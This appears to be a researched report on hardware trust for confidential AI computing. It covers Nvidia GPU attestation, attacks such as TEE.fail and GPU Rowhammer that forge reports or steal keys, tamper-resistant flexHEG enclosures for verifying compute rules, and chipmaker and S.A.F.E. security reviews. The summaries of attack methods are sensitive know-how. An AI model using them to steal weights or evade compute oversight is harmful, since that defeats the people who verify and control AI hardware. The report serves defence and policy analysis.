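- As certificate authority, Nvidia could certify a key that is not inside any GPU, and whoever held that key could sign false reports.
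- As publisher of reference values, it could approve firmware with a hidden weakness.
- As verifier, it could issue a false result or none at all.

Outsiders would have trouble noticing a bad reference value. The user in the forum thread asked whether anyone could reproduce the measurements without querying a GPU, and the reply gave no method. Gu and colleagues conclude that the closed design hinders thorough security checks.

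How much this matters depends on the relying party. The developer already trusts Nvidia to have designed the GPU properly, and Nvidia has strong commercial reasons to keep its customers' weights safe. A government that uses reports to check on Nvidia's customers is in a weaker position, because it relies for its answers on a company that profits from selling the chips and may be subject to another country's laws.

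Birkholz and colleagues describe several arrangements that reduce the dependence. One is to require the verifier itself to pass attestation before anyone accepts its results. This gives some assurance that nobody has tampered with the verifier, which is useful when a third party runs it. But an independent verifier that takes its certificates and reference values from Nvidia will repeat any errors in them.

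Another option is for the verifier to keep a list of the public keys of particular devices, or for the owner to run its own endorser, which vouches only for machines the owner possesses. For Nvidia GPUs, the list should hold device identity keys, because the attestation keys change with the firmware. A thief with Nvidia's root key could then forge an identity for a new GPU, but it would fail the check because it would not be on the list. This seems the most practical improvement for a data centre with a stable set of cards. Someone still has to establish at the start that each key belongs to a real chip, either by asking the maker or by analysing the device.

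Attestation also depends on the factory. If the maker generates keys on its own computers and copies them onto chips, it must protect those computers and the path to each chip. The keys used for that protection need protecting too, a problem that Birkholz and colleagues call recursive. Generating the key inside the chip avoids most of this, although the factory must still certify the right public key. One option in Google's profile combines at least 256 bits of randomness from inside the chip with at least 256 from outside, so someone who knows only one of the two cannot compute the secret.

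Outsiders can check reference values more easily when the maker publishes the firmware, as Apple and the Caliptra project do for at least some of theirs. Publishing the values in a standard file format helps less, but it makes it easier for other organisations to write verifiers. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes how the company does this for its network devices, using the CoRIM format. Nvidia signs those files under its own three-level certificate chain, so it still decides which firmware counts as correct.

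## Physical attacks and protection against tampering

An attestation report can be trusted only if the key that signed it has stayed secret. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and van Schaik LLC announced that they had extracted attestation keys from up-to-date Intel servers using equipment that cost less than $1,000.

### TEE.fail

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues connected a device to the wires between a server's processor and one of its memory modules, and recorded the encrypted data passing through them. Earlier research had put the price of such equipment at around $170,000. Chuang's team used second-hand parts and simple tools, and they argue that a hobbyist could do the same. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system, which the server's owner already has. Bruce Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) quotes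 a report that the attack takes three minutes.

On Intel servers, the team recovered the key that Intel certifies for each processor. SGX and TDX reports both depend on this key, so whoever holds it can sign a report that any computer is running a genuine Intel TEE, even a computer with another maker's CPU. The compromised server had the status "UpToDate", so a developer who rejected machines marked "OutOfDate" would still have accepted it.

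AMD's newest servers include a feature that hides encrypted memory from the host's software, in response to earlier attacks of the kind Wilke studied. The feature does not protect against a device on the memory bus, which researchers used to recover signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, inside an SEV-SNP virtual machine. According to The Hacker News (2025), the attack worked even though OpenSSL's code was written so that its timing does not depend on secrets.

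Both makers' chips relied on deterministic encryption, which turns repeated contents into repeated blocks, and this proved inadequate for server memory. Intel has told the team that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with a microcode update (a patch to the processor's internal instructions).

The team also defeated GPU attestation without breaking or opening an Nvidia GPU. They presented a valid report from a GPU in a different computer as their own, and the checks accepted it. A press account, *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, explains that Nvidia does not bind its GPU reports to a particular virtual machine. Using this GPU report and a forged CPU report, the team ran a chat interface for a language model and a service for hosting programming notebooks. Both passed Nvidia's attestation while running without any TEE.

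The same attack could work against the developer with 140 gigabytes of weights. The owner of a rented server would present the two reports, receive the key to the weights, and copy the decrypted weights out of ordinary memory. Binding the GPU's report to its encrypted session would not prevent this theft on its own, because the developer, relying on the forged CPU report, would already have sent the key to an unprotected machine. The owner could read the weights there before any GPU received them.

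Most of the services that Chuang and colleagues broke belong to blockchain networks, many of which let anyone join with a computer that passes attestation, wherever it is. One network, Secret, shared a single master key among all the computers that validate its transactions, and the team obtained it by breaking one enclave, without forging an attestation report. The Hacker News reported at the time that there was no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research.

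Two earlier attacks on SGX, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on servers with older DDR4 memory. WireTap, also from Georgia Tech and Purdue, likewise recorded encrypted memory. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, redirected memory addresses. Intel acknowledges that this let the attacker write to protected memory as well as read it.

### "Out of scope"

Intel maintained its position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope in its notice *TEE.fail* (28 October 2025). On the same day, AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations, for the same reason. Intel had also declined to give WireTap and Battering RAM an entry in the CVE list, the public catalogue of security flaws, so organisations that rely on that list to decide what needs attention would not find these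 attacks there.

Both companies had disclosed the limit, Intel in 2021 and AMD in a table in its technical paper on SEV-SNP. But the Confidential Computing Consortium treats listening on the wires between components as in scope for confidential computing, and Schneier argues that physical access is exactly what secure enclaves are supposed to withstand. A commenter on his post replied that enclaves mainly protect against malicious software and prove what code is running, and that full physical protection needs the kind of anti-tamper casing used for dedicated key-storage devices. The commenter's account fits current products better, though the marketing would lead customers to expect something closer to Schneier's.

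A developer who follows Intel's advice to check who controls a machine can refuse reports from any server whose platform certificate is not on the cloud company's list. This blocks an attacker who extracts a key from their own server. The check does not stop a dishonest technician who extracts the key from a listed server. The technician can use that key to sign reports for any number of fake machines until someone notices and revokes it. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain services are adopting such lists, or checks that a machine is in a known cloud data centre.

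Nvidia's threat model also excludes sophisticated physical attacks, but that exclusion does not adequately address the borrowed attestation report, because nobody had to touch the GPU's circuits to borrow it. Changing what the GPU signs could fix this problem, but the weakness in the CPUs' memory encryption will remain for the life of the servers.

### Rowhammer attacks on GPUs

Some attacks need no physical access. Memory chips store each bit as a charge in a cell, and the cells sit in rows. If a program accesses one row often enough in a short time, it can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows and flip bits there. This effect, called *Rowhammer*, lets a program change data it has no permission to change. The first such attack on a separate graphics card, *GPUHammer* (2025), flipped eight bits across four sections of memory on an Nvidia RTX A6000 workstation card.

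In 2026, three attacks, GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach, used flipped bits to take control of the whole computer. All three corrupt the GPU's page tables, which record where each program's data is stored. GDDRHammer and GeForge succeed only if the computer's *IOMMU* is off. This hardware limits which parts of main memory a device can reach. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) quotes counts of 1,171 bits flipped by GeForge on an RTX 3060, a consumer card, and 202 on a workstation card.

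*GPUBreach* (2026) describes an attack that works with the IOMMU on, because it also exploits a flaw in Nvidia's driver. The attack takes less than 20 seconds on an A6000, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability*. The Toronto team also stole cryptographic keys from another user's GPU memory. In another test, they changed one instruction in an Nvidia mathematics library and cut the accuracy of image-recognition models from as much as 80% to roughly zero, with almost no effect on response time.

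Nvidia's main advice was to turn on *error-correcting code* (ECC), extra bits stored with the data that let the GPU repair small errors. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, infer that these cards keep one byte of ECC for every 16 bytes of data. With that byte, the card can correct one flipped bit and detect two. Three flipped bits can look the same as one, and the card then "corrects" the wrong bit and continues with bad data.

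That protection was enough while flips were rare. With ECC off, Lin and colleagues produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four workstation models, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. They could turn ECC on only for the A6000, because the cloud hosting the other cards did not let them change the setting. In four sections of its memory, they recorded 94 errors that the card detected but could not repair, and one triple error that it repaired wrongly.

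The attack took over the host computer using either detected errors or silent triple errors. When the card detects an error, it shuts down every running program, but only after about 10 milliseconds, and the takeover needs less than one millisecond. The version based on detected errors requires the IOMMU to be off, while the version based on silent triple errors works with it on. Finding suitable memory cells took about four days, and the attack itself then took under two minutes.

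An attacker can disrupt service without taking control of the system, because each detected error forces a reset. Lin and colleagues caused about one such error an hour. They estimate that if a cloud provider needs 0.3 hours to bring a machine back, the GPU would be out of service for about five and a half hours a day.

| Memory type | Result |
|---|---|
| GDDR6, on Nvidia's Ampere generation | Flips on all four models that Lin and colleagues attacked; takeover despite ECC shown on the A6000 |
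| GDDR6, on newer cards | No flips in the tests by Lin and colleagues |
| GDDR6X | No flips |
| GDDR7 | No successful attack so far |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM), used in data-centre accelerators | No flips |

According to Tom's Hardware, GDDRHammer and GeForge tested 25 GPUs with GDDR6 and found most of them vulnerable, but could not compromise cards with GDDR6X or GDDR7.

The H100 and B200 use HBM, so no Rowhammer attack has been demonstrated on the accelerators that a developer would rent for a large model. These negative results deserve some caution, because the published rate on the A6000 rose from 16 flips per gigabyte to about 114,000 in roughly a year as researchers improved their attacks. Lin and colleagues point out that the A100 and later server GPUs still use ECC of about the same strength. A triple error on those GPUs could also give an attacker control, if someone found a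 way to cause one.

Nvidia published a security notice on 21 August 2026. According to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, the company now recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together, watching for unusual numbers of memory errors and restricting untrusted programs. The researchers advise against sharing one GPU between customers who do not trust each other. An H100 in confidential mode is already not shared in this way.

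### Protecting the memory and the package

An attacker cannot clip a device onto a wire that stays inside the chip's package, which helps protect an H100's memory and a TPM built into the processor. A server's main memory is hard to protect this way because operators want large amounts of it in replaceable modules. Soldering the memory to the board would remove the slots but leave the contacts exposed. One reader of Schneier's post added that a remote customer would have no reasonable way to confirm that the memory was soldered.

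If the wires must stay exposed, the memory needs encryption that produces different ciphertext with every write, as in the first SGX processors. This would defeat the method behind WireTap and TEE.fail, but Chuang and colleagues say that extending it to the much larger memory of a server needs more research.

As a software stopgap, TEE.fail suggests pairing every 64 bits of data with a 64-bit counter before encryption so that no block repeats, according to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's post. This doubles the memory the data occupies, so 140 gigabytes of weights would need 280. A programmer could reserve the method for small secrets such as keys, but customers cannot apply it to Intel's attestation key, because Intel wrote the enclave that holds it.

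Integrity checks detect altered data, so they can help against Battering RAM, which changes memory, but not against an attacker who only eavesdrops. Intel recommends its cryptographic integrity mode for detecting altered data, although that mode does not stop replay attacks.

Integrity checks on GPU memory would also expose bits flipped by Rowhammer. Lin and colleagues also list stronger ECC as a remedy, along with memory chips that count how often a program opens each row and refresh the neighbouring rows before their bits flip. All of these remedies add overhead, and most need new hardware. The existing ECC on GDDR6 cards already takes 6.25% of the memory and slows some programs by up to 10%.

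### Sensors, meshes and fingerprints

Other defences are designed to detect intruders. Petrie and Aarne (2025) survey these defences for AI accelerators in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a report commissioned by ARIA, a British research funding agency.

Voltage sensors guard against *glitching*, in which an attacker briefly disturbs a chip's power supply to cause an error. If the error happens during secure boot, the chip may accept firmware without a valid signature. Designers can also have the chip repeat important steps and compare the results. Other sensors detect lasers, radiation, and extreme or suddenly changing temperatures.

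A *conductive mesh* is a long, folded conductor that the manufacturer embeds in the walls of the enclosure to detect tampering. A circuit continuously measures the conductor's resistance or capacitance, which changes if drilling breaks or moves it. A newer idea is to send radio waves around the inside of the enclosure and check for changes in the response, but tests of the prototype used only metal probes.

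Manufacturing variation can make constant measurement unnecessary. No two chips or meshes are exactly alike, and in a *physically unclonable function* (PUF), a circuit turns the tiny differences into a secret key. The device does not need to store the key because it can produce it again by repeating the measurements. If the PUF uses the mesh in the enclosure wall, cutting the wall changes the measurements, and the device can no longer produce the key that signs its attestation reports.

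A PUF needs no battery, a considerable advantage for equipment that may sit unplugged in a warehouse. But producing the key may take seconds, whereas active sensors can respond in about a millisecond, so a fast attack could finish before the device detected it. While the device is using the key, the key also passes through ordinary circuits, where an attacker with laboratory tools might read it. Petrie and Aarne suggest laying out the enclosure so that nobody can reach those circuits without first destroying the PUF.

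### Leaving evidence or destroying the secret

A *tamper-evident* device is useful only if an inspector looks for the damage and someone acts on what the inspector finds. Seals are the simplest example, and Petrie and Aarne propose combining them with the cameras that data centres already have, as inspectors do for nuclear materials. They note that some Cold War seals could apparently be defeated, but think it would be hard to defeat the seals on a large share of a data centre's accelerators unnoticed.

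A rough calculation supports using random inspections to detect tampering. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 accelerators, the owner has altered 100 of them, and inspectors examine 300 chosen at random. If an inspection always reveals tampering, the chance of missing every altered device is about 0.99^300, or 5%. If an inspection reveals tampering only half the time, the chance rises to about 0.995^300, or 22%. Repeated visits would reduce both figures.

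The same inspection is nearly useless against an owner who alters one device, because the inspectors have a 3% chance of picking it. This hardly matters for a rule about large training runs, since one accelerator cannot train a frontier model. It is a serious problem for attestation, because TEE.fail needed only one server to produce a key that could sign reports for any number of others. Random inspections are therefore better for enforcing rules about large amounts of computing than for protecting keys, unless each key is valid for only one registered machine and the verifier can detect when two machines use it.

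A *tamper-responsive* device detects an intrusion and, without waiting for an inspector, erases its keys or stops working before the attacker reaches the keys. The sensors need a battery so that an attacker cannot disable them by unplugging the machine first. Petrie and Aarne also suggest that each device regularly report that all is well, so that a missing report prompts someone to investigate.

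What a device should destroy when it detects tampering depends on what it protects. Erasing the weights and keys is enough to keep a model's weights secret, and it leaves the owner with a working but empty accelerator. If the aim is to stop the owner from using the accelerator in a forbidden way, erasing the keys may achieve nothing, because the owner wants the processor, not its secrets. Encrypting the firmware that the accelerator needs would help a little, but a single leaked unencrypted copy could make every disabled chip usable again.

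Petrie and Aarne consider physically destroying the chip to protect against tampering. Capacitors could send a damaging voltage through the chip. Designers could also spread thousands of one-time switches through the circuits, which would make the chip permanently unusable when triggered. The most experimental option is a layer of nanothermite, a material that burns very hot, on the chip's surface. Petrie and Aarne single out capacitors as a good option for existing accelerators because they need no change to the main chip.

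False alarms are expensive if the response to tampering is to destroy the accelerator. If 10,000 accelerators each had a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of a false alarm, the operator would lose about ten working accelerators a year. A tamper-evident seal that breaks by accident only requires a visit from an inspector.

An openly adversarial owner may refuse to let inspectors in, or may break the seals in front of them. In that case, only a tamper-responsive device still has an effect.

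### The flexHEG secure enclosure

Petrie and Aarne apply these ideas in a proposed system called *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees* (flexHEG). It would let an AI developer prove claims about its computing, such as that a training run stayed below an agreed size, without revealing the model. A small guarantee processor would monitor the accelerator and check that it follows the rules. A secure enclosure would stop the owner from interfering with either.

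They set 25 requirements for the whole system. Several apply to the enclosure, which must resist invasive attacks, fit standard racks, work with existing cooling, rarely raise false alarms and not make the hardware much less reliable. They roughly guess that an extra cost of 1 to 2% would be acceptable in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations require it and 20% with strong political support.

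Outsiders must also be able to verify that the system has no hidden flaws or means of surveillance. The best existing enclosures protect small cryptographic processors made by IBM and Private Machines, but their makers disclose little about the defences, probably because they rely partly on secrecy. Two rival governments are unlikely to trust an enclosure whose design they cannot examine, so a flexHEG enclosure would have to work even after its design became known.

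#### Where to draw the boundary

The enclosure could surround one chip, one accelerator board, a server tray, a whole rack or even a building. Anything that crosses the boundary needs encryption, so a smaller enclosure means more encrypted traffic. Petrie and Aarne estimate the share of an H100's computing power that this encryption would use by multiplying the traffic in bytes per second by about 75 operations per byte, then dividing by the chip's 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second. The result is about 3% for traffic between GPUs, at 900 gigabytes per second, and about 11% for all traffic to the accelerator's own memory, at 3,000 gigabytes per second. Dedicated encryption circuits might lower these figures, but the higher figure for memory traffic is a reason to keep the memory inside the enclosure.

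An enclosure around the accelerator alone would not have stopped TEE.fail, which targeted the CPU's memory. This may be acceptable for flexHEG, because its guarantee processor is meant to do its own checking and to encrypt data entering and leaving the enclosure. A developer who relies on a confidential virtual machine would also need the CPU and its memory modules inside a protected boundary. No enclosure protects against Rowhammer, because the attacking program is already running inside.

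#### Cooling

Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which has to leave an enclosure designed to have no openings. The protective layer can go between the chip and its cooling plate, but it must then be very thin and conduct heat extremely well. Alternatively, the cooling plate can go inside the enclosure, with air or liquid passing through the wall.

Ventilation holes in an enclosure can also let an attacker insert tools. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the holes with a metal-coated foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path inside, and using radio measurements to detect whether anyone has disturbed the foam. With liquid cooling, the coolant inside could circulate in a closed loop and transfer its heat to a second loop at the enclosure wall. This seems neater because no opening would lead to the electronics, but it adds parts that can leak or fail inside an enclosure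 that nobody is supposed to open.

#### Repair

Technicians normally open a server to replace a faulty part. If they can open a flexHEG enclosure, an attacker posing as a technician can too, so Petrie and Aarne would prefer that nobody open it after it leaves the factory. Larger enclosures are quicker to design because they don't have to fit closely around a particular chip, but they hold more accelerators and so are much more likely to need a repair. If each accelerator had a 5% chance of failing in a year, an enclosure with eight would have a 34% chance of at least one failure, and an enclosure with 72 would have a 98% chance.

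The operator could install spare accelerators and keep using the enclosure after some fail. This works best where every accelerator connects through central switches, as in Nvidia's 72-GPU racks. In a grid like that of Google's TPUs, data passes from one chip to the next, so the other chips must route data around a failed one. A large enclosure also gives an attacker more wall to search for a weak spot, and access to more accelerators if they get in.

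#### State of development

As of April 2025, the enclosure existed only as a set of design options. A flexHEG prototype measured an accelerator's power use but did not provide a tamper-proof casing. Petrie and Aarne recommended starting with a tamper-evident enclosure for existing data centres. They estimated that adapting known methods would take 2 to 10 person-years and that operators could deploy the result within one to three years. They gave tamper resistance a lower priority, partly because they expected companies to develop it anyway to protect model weights.

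They aimed to deploy the full system at large scale by 2027 and estimated that a major development effort would cost $10 million to $100 million. Building the protection into new chips would take longer. They estimated that chipmakers would need one to four years to change their designs, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier AI development. Even if chipmakers had started that month, the change would have been complete between late 2028 and early 2033.

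How well the finished enclosure would resist attack is uncertain. Nobody has publicly broken the current IBM and Private Machines devices, although researchers broke an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available today, but they could not estimate the cost of defeating each additional device. That cost matters more to a government worried about thousands of accelerators than whether a laboratory can open one.

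## How chipmakers and outside reviewers test the hardware

Nobody can reliably estimate how hard a chip is to break until someone competent has tried. The chipmaker tries first, because it has the design long before anyone else and can still change it. Outside reviewers usually test the chip later, and their findings depend a good deal on what the chipmaker lets them see.

### From design to finished chip

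Engineers begin work on the part of an accelerator that checks firmware signatures at start-up by writing a *threat model*, a document that lists what the part protects, who might attack it and which openings attackers can reach. Valamehr (2026) says in *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* that Intel reviews threat models before it finalises a design. Later tests rarely expose wrong assumptions in a threat model, because engineers test the product against that same model. Intel and AMD excluded devices on the memory bus from their threat models, so they did not count the TEE.fail attack, which used such a device, as a security failure.

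Engineers then write the circuit as code, and reviewers read it for mistakes such as a debugging port that can reach a secret key. *Formal verification* is more thorough. An engineer states a property, for example that no sequence of inputs ever carries the key to the port, and a program tries to prove it for every state the circuit can reach. A block with only 300 bits of storage has up to 2^300 states, too many to check one by one, so the program relies on mathematical shortcuts, which tend to fail on large designs. A proof also covers only the property the engineer stated.

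*Simulation* runs the design in software before any chip exists. Engineers can load real firmware and watch any signal, but a simulation runs far slower than a chip and tests only the inputs they choose. *Fuzzing* means sending the firmware huge numbers of random or malformed messages and watching for crashes. It is good at finding memory errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer, but much worse at finding logic errors, where the firmware does the wrong thing without crashing. SecurityWeek reported that logic errors were the most common flaw in an early version of Intel's TDX, and that only two of the flaws were memory errors.

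The first finished chips go to a laboratory. In a leakage test, engineers record the chip's power use or radio emissions while it uses a key, then look for statistical patterns that depend on the key. In a fault-injection test, they disturb the chip while it checks a signature and see whether it accepts an invalid one. *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) describes a recent fault-injection test at NCC Group, a security company. Testers there tried to bypass an unnamed device's secure boot by injecting faults into its main chip, and quickly showed that such attacks were plausible.

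A flaw in the read-only boot code is the most expensive kind to find late. It is easy to fix while the chip is still being designed, but after manufacture the maker has to produce a new version of the chip, and the chips already sold keep the flaw. Firmware that loads later can sometimes prevent attackers from reaching the flaw, but not if they can take control before that firmware runs.

Makers also reuse designs, so one mistake can affect several products. In 2021, outside researchers published a paper on vulnerabilities in Tegra, Nvidia's line of processors for smaller devices. Nvidia acknowledged in its *Security Notice* (2021) that four generations of its GPUs, from Maxwell to Turing, could also be exposed if an attacker had compromised the hypervisor or had direct access to the GPU, which an owner always has. Ampere, the next generation, was not affected.

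Chipmakers can patch most other flaws after release. In September 2024, Google researchers told AMD that its CPUs used an insecure hash function to check microcode signatures. An attacker could use the flaw to compromise virtual machines protected by SEV-SNP. SecurityWeek reports that AMD sent computer makers a fix in December, about 45 days before the public learned of the problem.

A patch helps a remote customer only if the customer can tell which machines have it. Each trusted component of TDX therefore has a security version number, which appears in attestation reports. After fixing a serious flaw, Intel can arrange for verifiers to see that machines with older versions are less secure.

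### What the makers publish about their own testing

Intel's in-house attack team is called INT31. Valamehr, one of its directors, says its work includes vulnerability research on hardware and firmware, tests on complete machines, and hackathons aimed at attacks that cross several layers. Kodalapura, also of INT31, says the team helped define a set of whole-platform TDX threats that Intel's larger testing teams could use.

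On its acknowledgements page, Nvidia credits its Offensive Security Research team with at least eleven vulnerabilities numbered in 2025. An Nvidia job advertisement for an *Offensive Hardware Security Researcher* describes research on "cutting-edge SoC and GPU designs". In a technical article, Nvidia warns that the management controllers in servers such as its DGX H100 often run outside normal security monitoring, and that an intruder who takes one over may be difficult or impossible to detect.

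These publications are evidence that the teams exist and find flaws. Outsiders cannot tell from them how much of an H100 anyone has examined, because companies publish the bugs they fix but seldom publish tests that found nothing.

Counts of published flaws are a poor substitute for testing. Intel (2026) advertises that AMD reported 77% more vulnerabilities than Intel did in confidential computing firmware between 2023 and 2025. AMD's firmware may have more flaws, which is the explanation that favors Intel, but it's also possible that more people examined AMD's firmware or that the two companies count vulnerabilities differently.

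All these companies accept reports from outsiders, on terms that favour the maker. Nvidia's disclosure programme accepts only new flaws that the researcher has demonstrated on the latest public version of a product. This suits customers who install updates, but not cases where owners attack their own chips, because they can stay on an old version. AMD's bounty programme sets each payment case by case, at AMD's discretion, and forbids researchers to discuss a flaw without AMD's written consent. That restriction gives AMD time to write a patch and control over when customers find out.

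The makers' threat models limit what these programmes can achieve, because even a careful report of an out-of-scope attack may not lead to a fix. When researchers published a tool for tracing the memory accesses of TDX virtual machines, AMD considered whether the methods affected its own products, and concluded in its *TDXRay* notice that the methods were all known, documented and out of scope.

Google's most detailed publications on this subject are about other companies' chips. Google rents out machines that use Intel and AMD processors, so flaws in those processors affect Google too.

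### The S.A.F.E. programme

Large cloud companies used to commission separate audits of the same firmware and keep the results private. In October 2023, Microsoft and Google helped the Open Compute Project, a non-profit organisation that shares data-centre hardware designs, launch a common audit process. The project's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2023), or S.A.F.E., sets out the rules.

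The chipmaker picks a reviewer from an approved list. A committee approves reviewers for the list and gives most weight to sample reports, partly because showing why code probably has no flaw takes much more work than demonstrating a flaw. New reviewers serve a year's probation. The committee excludes firms that are controlled by a company they audit or affiliated with sellers of vulnerabilities.

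Reviewers read the source code of both the read-only boot code and the updatable firmware. Kondziela and colleagues also ask for internal design documents, circuit diagrams and access to the maker's engineers. The review can have three scopes, each building on the one before:

- Scope 1 covers the code and architecture, including secure boot, passwords left in the code and forgotten debugging access.
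- Scope 2 covers the boundaries between components, including TEEs, attestation and encrypted links. On one device, NCC Group found an unclear boundary between the main system and a new TEE, which would have let an attacker in one exploit the other.
- Scope 3 covers physical attacks. IOActive (2026), another reviewer, recommends reading the circuit design as well as testing for leakage and faults.

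Different parts of one chip can have different scopes. In the framework's example, a CPU's root of trust needs scope 3 because it holds a long-term key, while scope 2 is enough for the ordinary cores. A buyer who reads "scope 3" in an advertisement should ask which part it refers to.

The reviewer writes a detailed report, which normally stays confidential, and a short one for publication. The short report is a signed, machine-readable file that lists the maker, the device, the scope of the review, a hash of the firmware reviewed, and each vulnerability with a severity score and a brief summary.

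The Open Compute Project's S.A.F.E. review doesn't pass or fail devices. A device can complete it with known flaws, provided that the report lists them, and that list is much more informative than the program's logo. The program's labels wrongly suggest that a device has passed. The *OCP S.A.F.E. Program* page offers makers the logo and the designation "approved product", and the firmware company AMI describes itself as having earned "OCP S.A.F.E Approved" status.

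The maker also controls publication, since according to Kondziela and colleagues a reviewer publishes nothing unless the maker explicitly requests it. The maker can hold back a finding, or the whole report, while it works on a fix, typically for up to 90 days. A missing report may therefore mean that there was no review, that a fix is under way or that the maker disliked the result. The reviewer, for its part, can refuse to issue a short report if the maker supplied too little information.

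Microsoft's announcement, *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework* (Bryankel, 2023), lists AMD as one of the first companies to prototype publishing a short report, for its MI300X GPUs. It mentions no other accelerator, but it dates from the programme's first month and so doesn't cover what Nvidia or others have published since. A buyer can check the programme's public repository for later reports.

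Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-6016, February 2025* (2025) describes three flaws in the MI300X's management controller, one of them rated high, that could interrupt service or corrupt data. An earlier review of the same product line should have caught them only if it covered that controller and that version of its firmware, which is why the scope and the hash matter.

S.A.F.E. originally left each buyer to decide which protections a device should have. In January 2026, the Open Compute Project added a list of requirements called S.O.L.I.D. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, an article that promotes Keysight's review service, lists several that apply to accelerators, including a root of trust that resists faults and leakage, protection against reinstalling old firmware, and hardware encryption of system memory. If the encryption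 requirement covers memory inside the package, an H100 would not meet it, and the reviewer would have to record whether the device is secure despite the gap.

### Google's reviews of AMD and Intel

The most detailed public reviews with source-code access cover CPUs. These reviews still matter to someone renting GPUs, because confidential mode on an H100 depends on the CPU's trusted execution environment (TEE).

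| | AMD secure processor (2022) | Intel TDX 1.0 (2023) | Intel TDX 1.5 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Firmware of the security processor in third-generation EPYC CPUs | Core TDX software | Live migration and nested virtual machines |
| Access | Source code | Source code before release, Intel's documents and simulation | Source code, Intel's documents and a working machine |
| Duration | Several months | Nine months | Five months |
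| Confirmed vulnerabilities | 19 | 10 | 5 |
| Fixes | AMD released mitigations | Before the processors' production release | In later versions of the TDX module |

Cohen, Forshaw and colleagues (2022) tested AMD's cryptography and its handling of virtual machines in *AMD Secure Processor for Confidential Computing Security Review*. They found one flaw that revealed a virtual machine's launch secrets after the host had deactivated the machine, and another that let the signature-checking code write outside its own memory. The review took several months, according to Google Cloud's *Security through collaboration*. Tom's Hardware's *AMD, Google Partner in Unprecedented, EPYC Cybersecurity Effort* puts the whole partnership between AMD and Google at five years.

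Google's team considered 81 possible lines of attack in its review of TDX 1.0. Ten were real vulnerabilities, and five more led Intel to add precautions, according to Security Affairs' *Google researchers found multiple security issues in Intel TDX*. One of the ten could have let an attacker run code in a highly privileged mode and compromise every virtual machine that TDX protected. Intel fixed it before the processors went into production.

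The next review covered TDX 1.5, which added *live migration*, the ability to move a virtual machine to another server while it keeps running. This made the trusted code much larger. The TDX module grew by 34,862 lines, of which 8,034 only define data and settings. Previously, the module could only build a virtual machine from scratch. It can now also assemble one from encrypted pieces sent from another server. The untrusted host delivers the pieces, and the module may pause partway through to let the host do other work, so it has to check when it resumes that nothing has changed.

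*Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* describes five vulnerabilities in this version. One let the hypervisor fully compromise a protected virtual machine, and the other four leaked the TDX module's confidential memory. Valamehr counts another 35 weaknesses, bugs and suggestions. All five vulnerabilities were in the production release that customers had been running. Google found no evidence of attacks on its own customers. Conventional code-scanning tools found little, and the team also used Google's Gemini model. Intel says it is considering similar methods for its own products.

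A joint team from Microsoft and Intel had already reviewed TDX 1.5 and listed at least six vulnerabilities, yet Google's team found new ones. Researchers also found new flaws in AMD's SEV-SNP after Google reviewed it in 2022. That review described an attack on the reverse map table, and three years later Schlüter and Shinde broke the table's set-up. In 2026, Tom's Hardware reported another attack on SEV-SNP that lets a malicious host read protected memory and forge attestation reports without physical access. Reviews reduce the number of flaws, but finding no more is weak evidence that none remain.

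### Source access, black-box tests and open designs

With source code, reviewers can trace an error to its cause and look for the same mistake elsewhere, but the maker controls what material they get. Google's second TDX team could not review MCHECK, a closed-source component that checks the machine's configuration, because Intel did not make the code available. The team also did not cover the SGX enclave that signs TDX reports, whose signing keys Chuang and colleagues attacked, or side channels that reveal memory access patterns.

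*Black-box* reviewers work without the source code and need no permission. They test the product that customers buy and can ignore the maker's view of what is in scope. TEE.fail came from this kind of work, as did the IBM and Ohio State study of the H100, first published as *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025). The study's team found that the host could still read some registers but couldn't tell why, which an engineer with the source code might work out in an afternoon.

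An open design allows both approaches. In August and September 2023, Microsoft hired NCC Group to review Caliptra, the open root of trust, under S.A.F.E. The review, which included Caliptra's countermeasures against induced faults, found 26 vulnerabilities, and NCC Group says the Caliptra team dealt with them before publication. That is more than Google found in any of its three reviews, though the products and counting methods differ too much for a ranking. Because Caliptra is open, anyone can read the repaired code. Intel publishes the TDX module's source too, so outsiders can check those repairs, but for closed parts such as MCHECK they have to rely on Intel's statements.

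The best combination for a buyer seems to be source review before release, followed by black-box testing of the finished chip, because each can catch flaws the other misses.

### Checking that the reviewed firmware is running

A review of one firmware version is of little use if the rented card runs another. The hash in a S.A.F.E. short report lets a buyer check:

1. The buyer verifies the reviewer's signature on the short report, then reads the scope and the list of flaws.
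2. The buyer requests an attestation report from the device and checks it in the usual way.
3. The buyer compares the firmware measurement in the attestation report with the hash in the short report.

A match means an independent firm examined the firmware the device reports. The buyer then depends less on the maker, whose own reference values show only that it approved the code. Intel planned a live demonstration of the whole chain for October 2023.

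The device and the reviewer must hash exactly the same data, or their hashes will differ even when the firmware is correct. The reviewer reads source code while the device runs a compiled file, so someone must also confirm that the file was compiled from that source. Every update changes the hash. The framework requires a review of every production version, but a maker may release an urgent patch before it is reviewed. The buyer must then choose between reviewed firmware with a known vulnerability and patched firmware that no outsider has reviewed.

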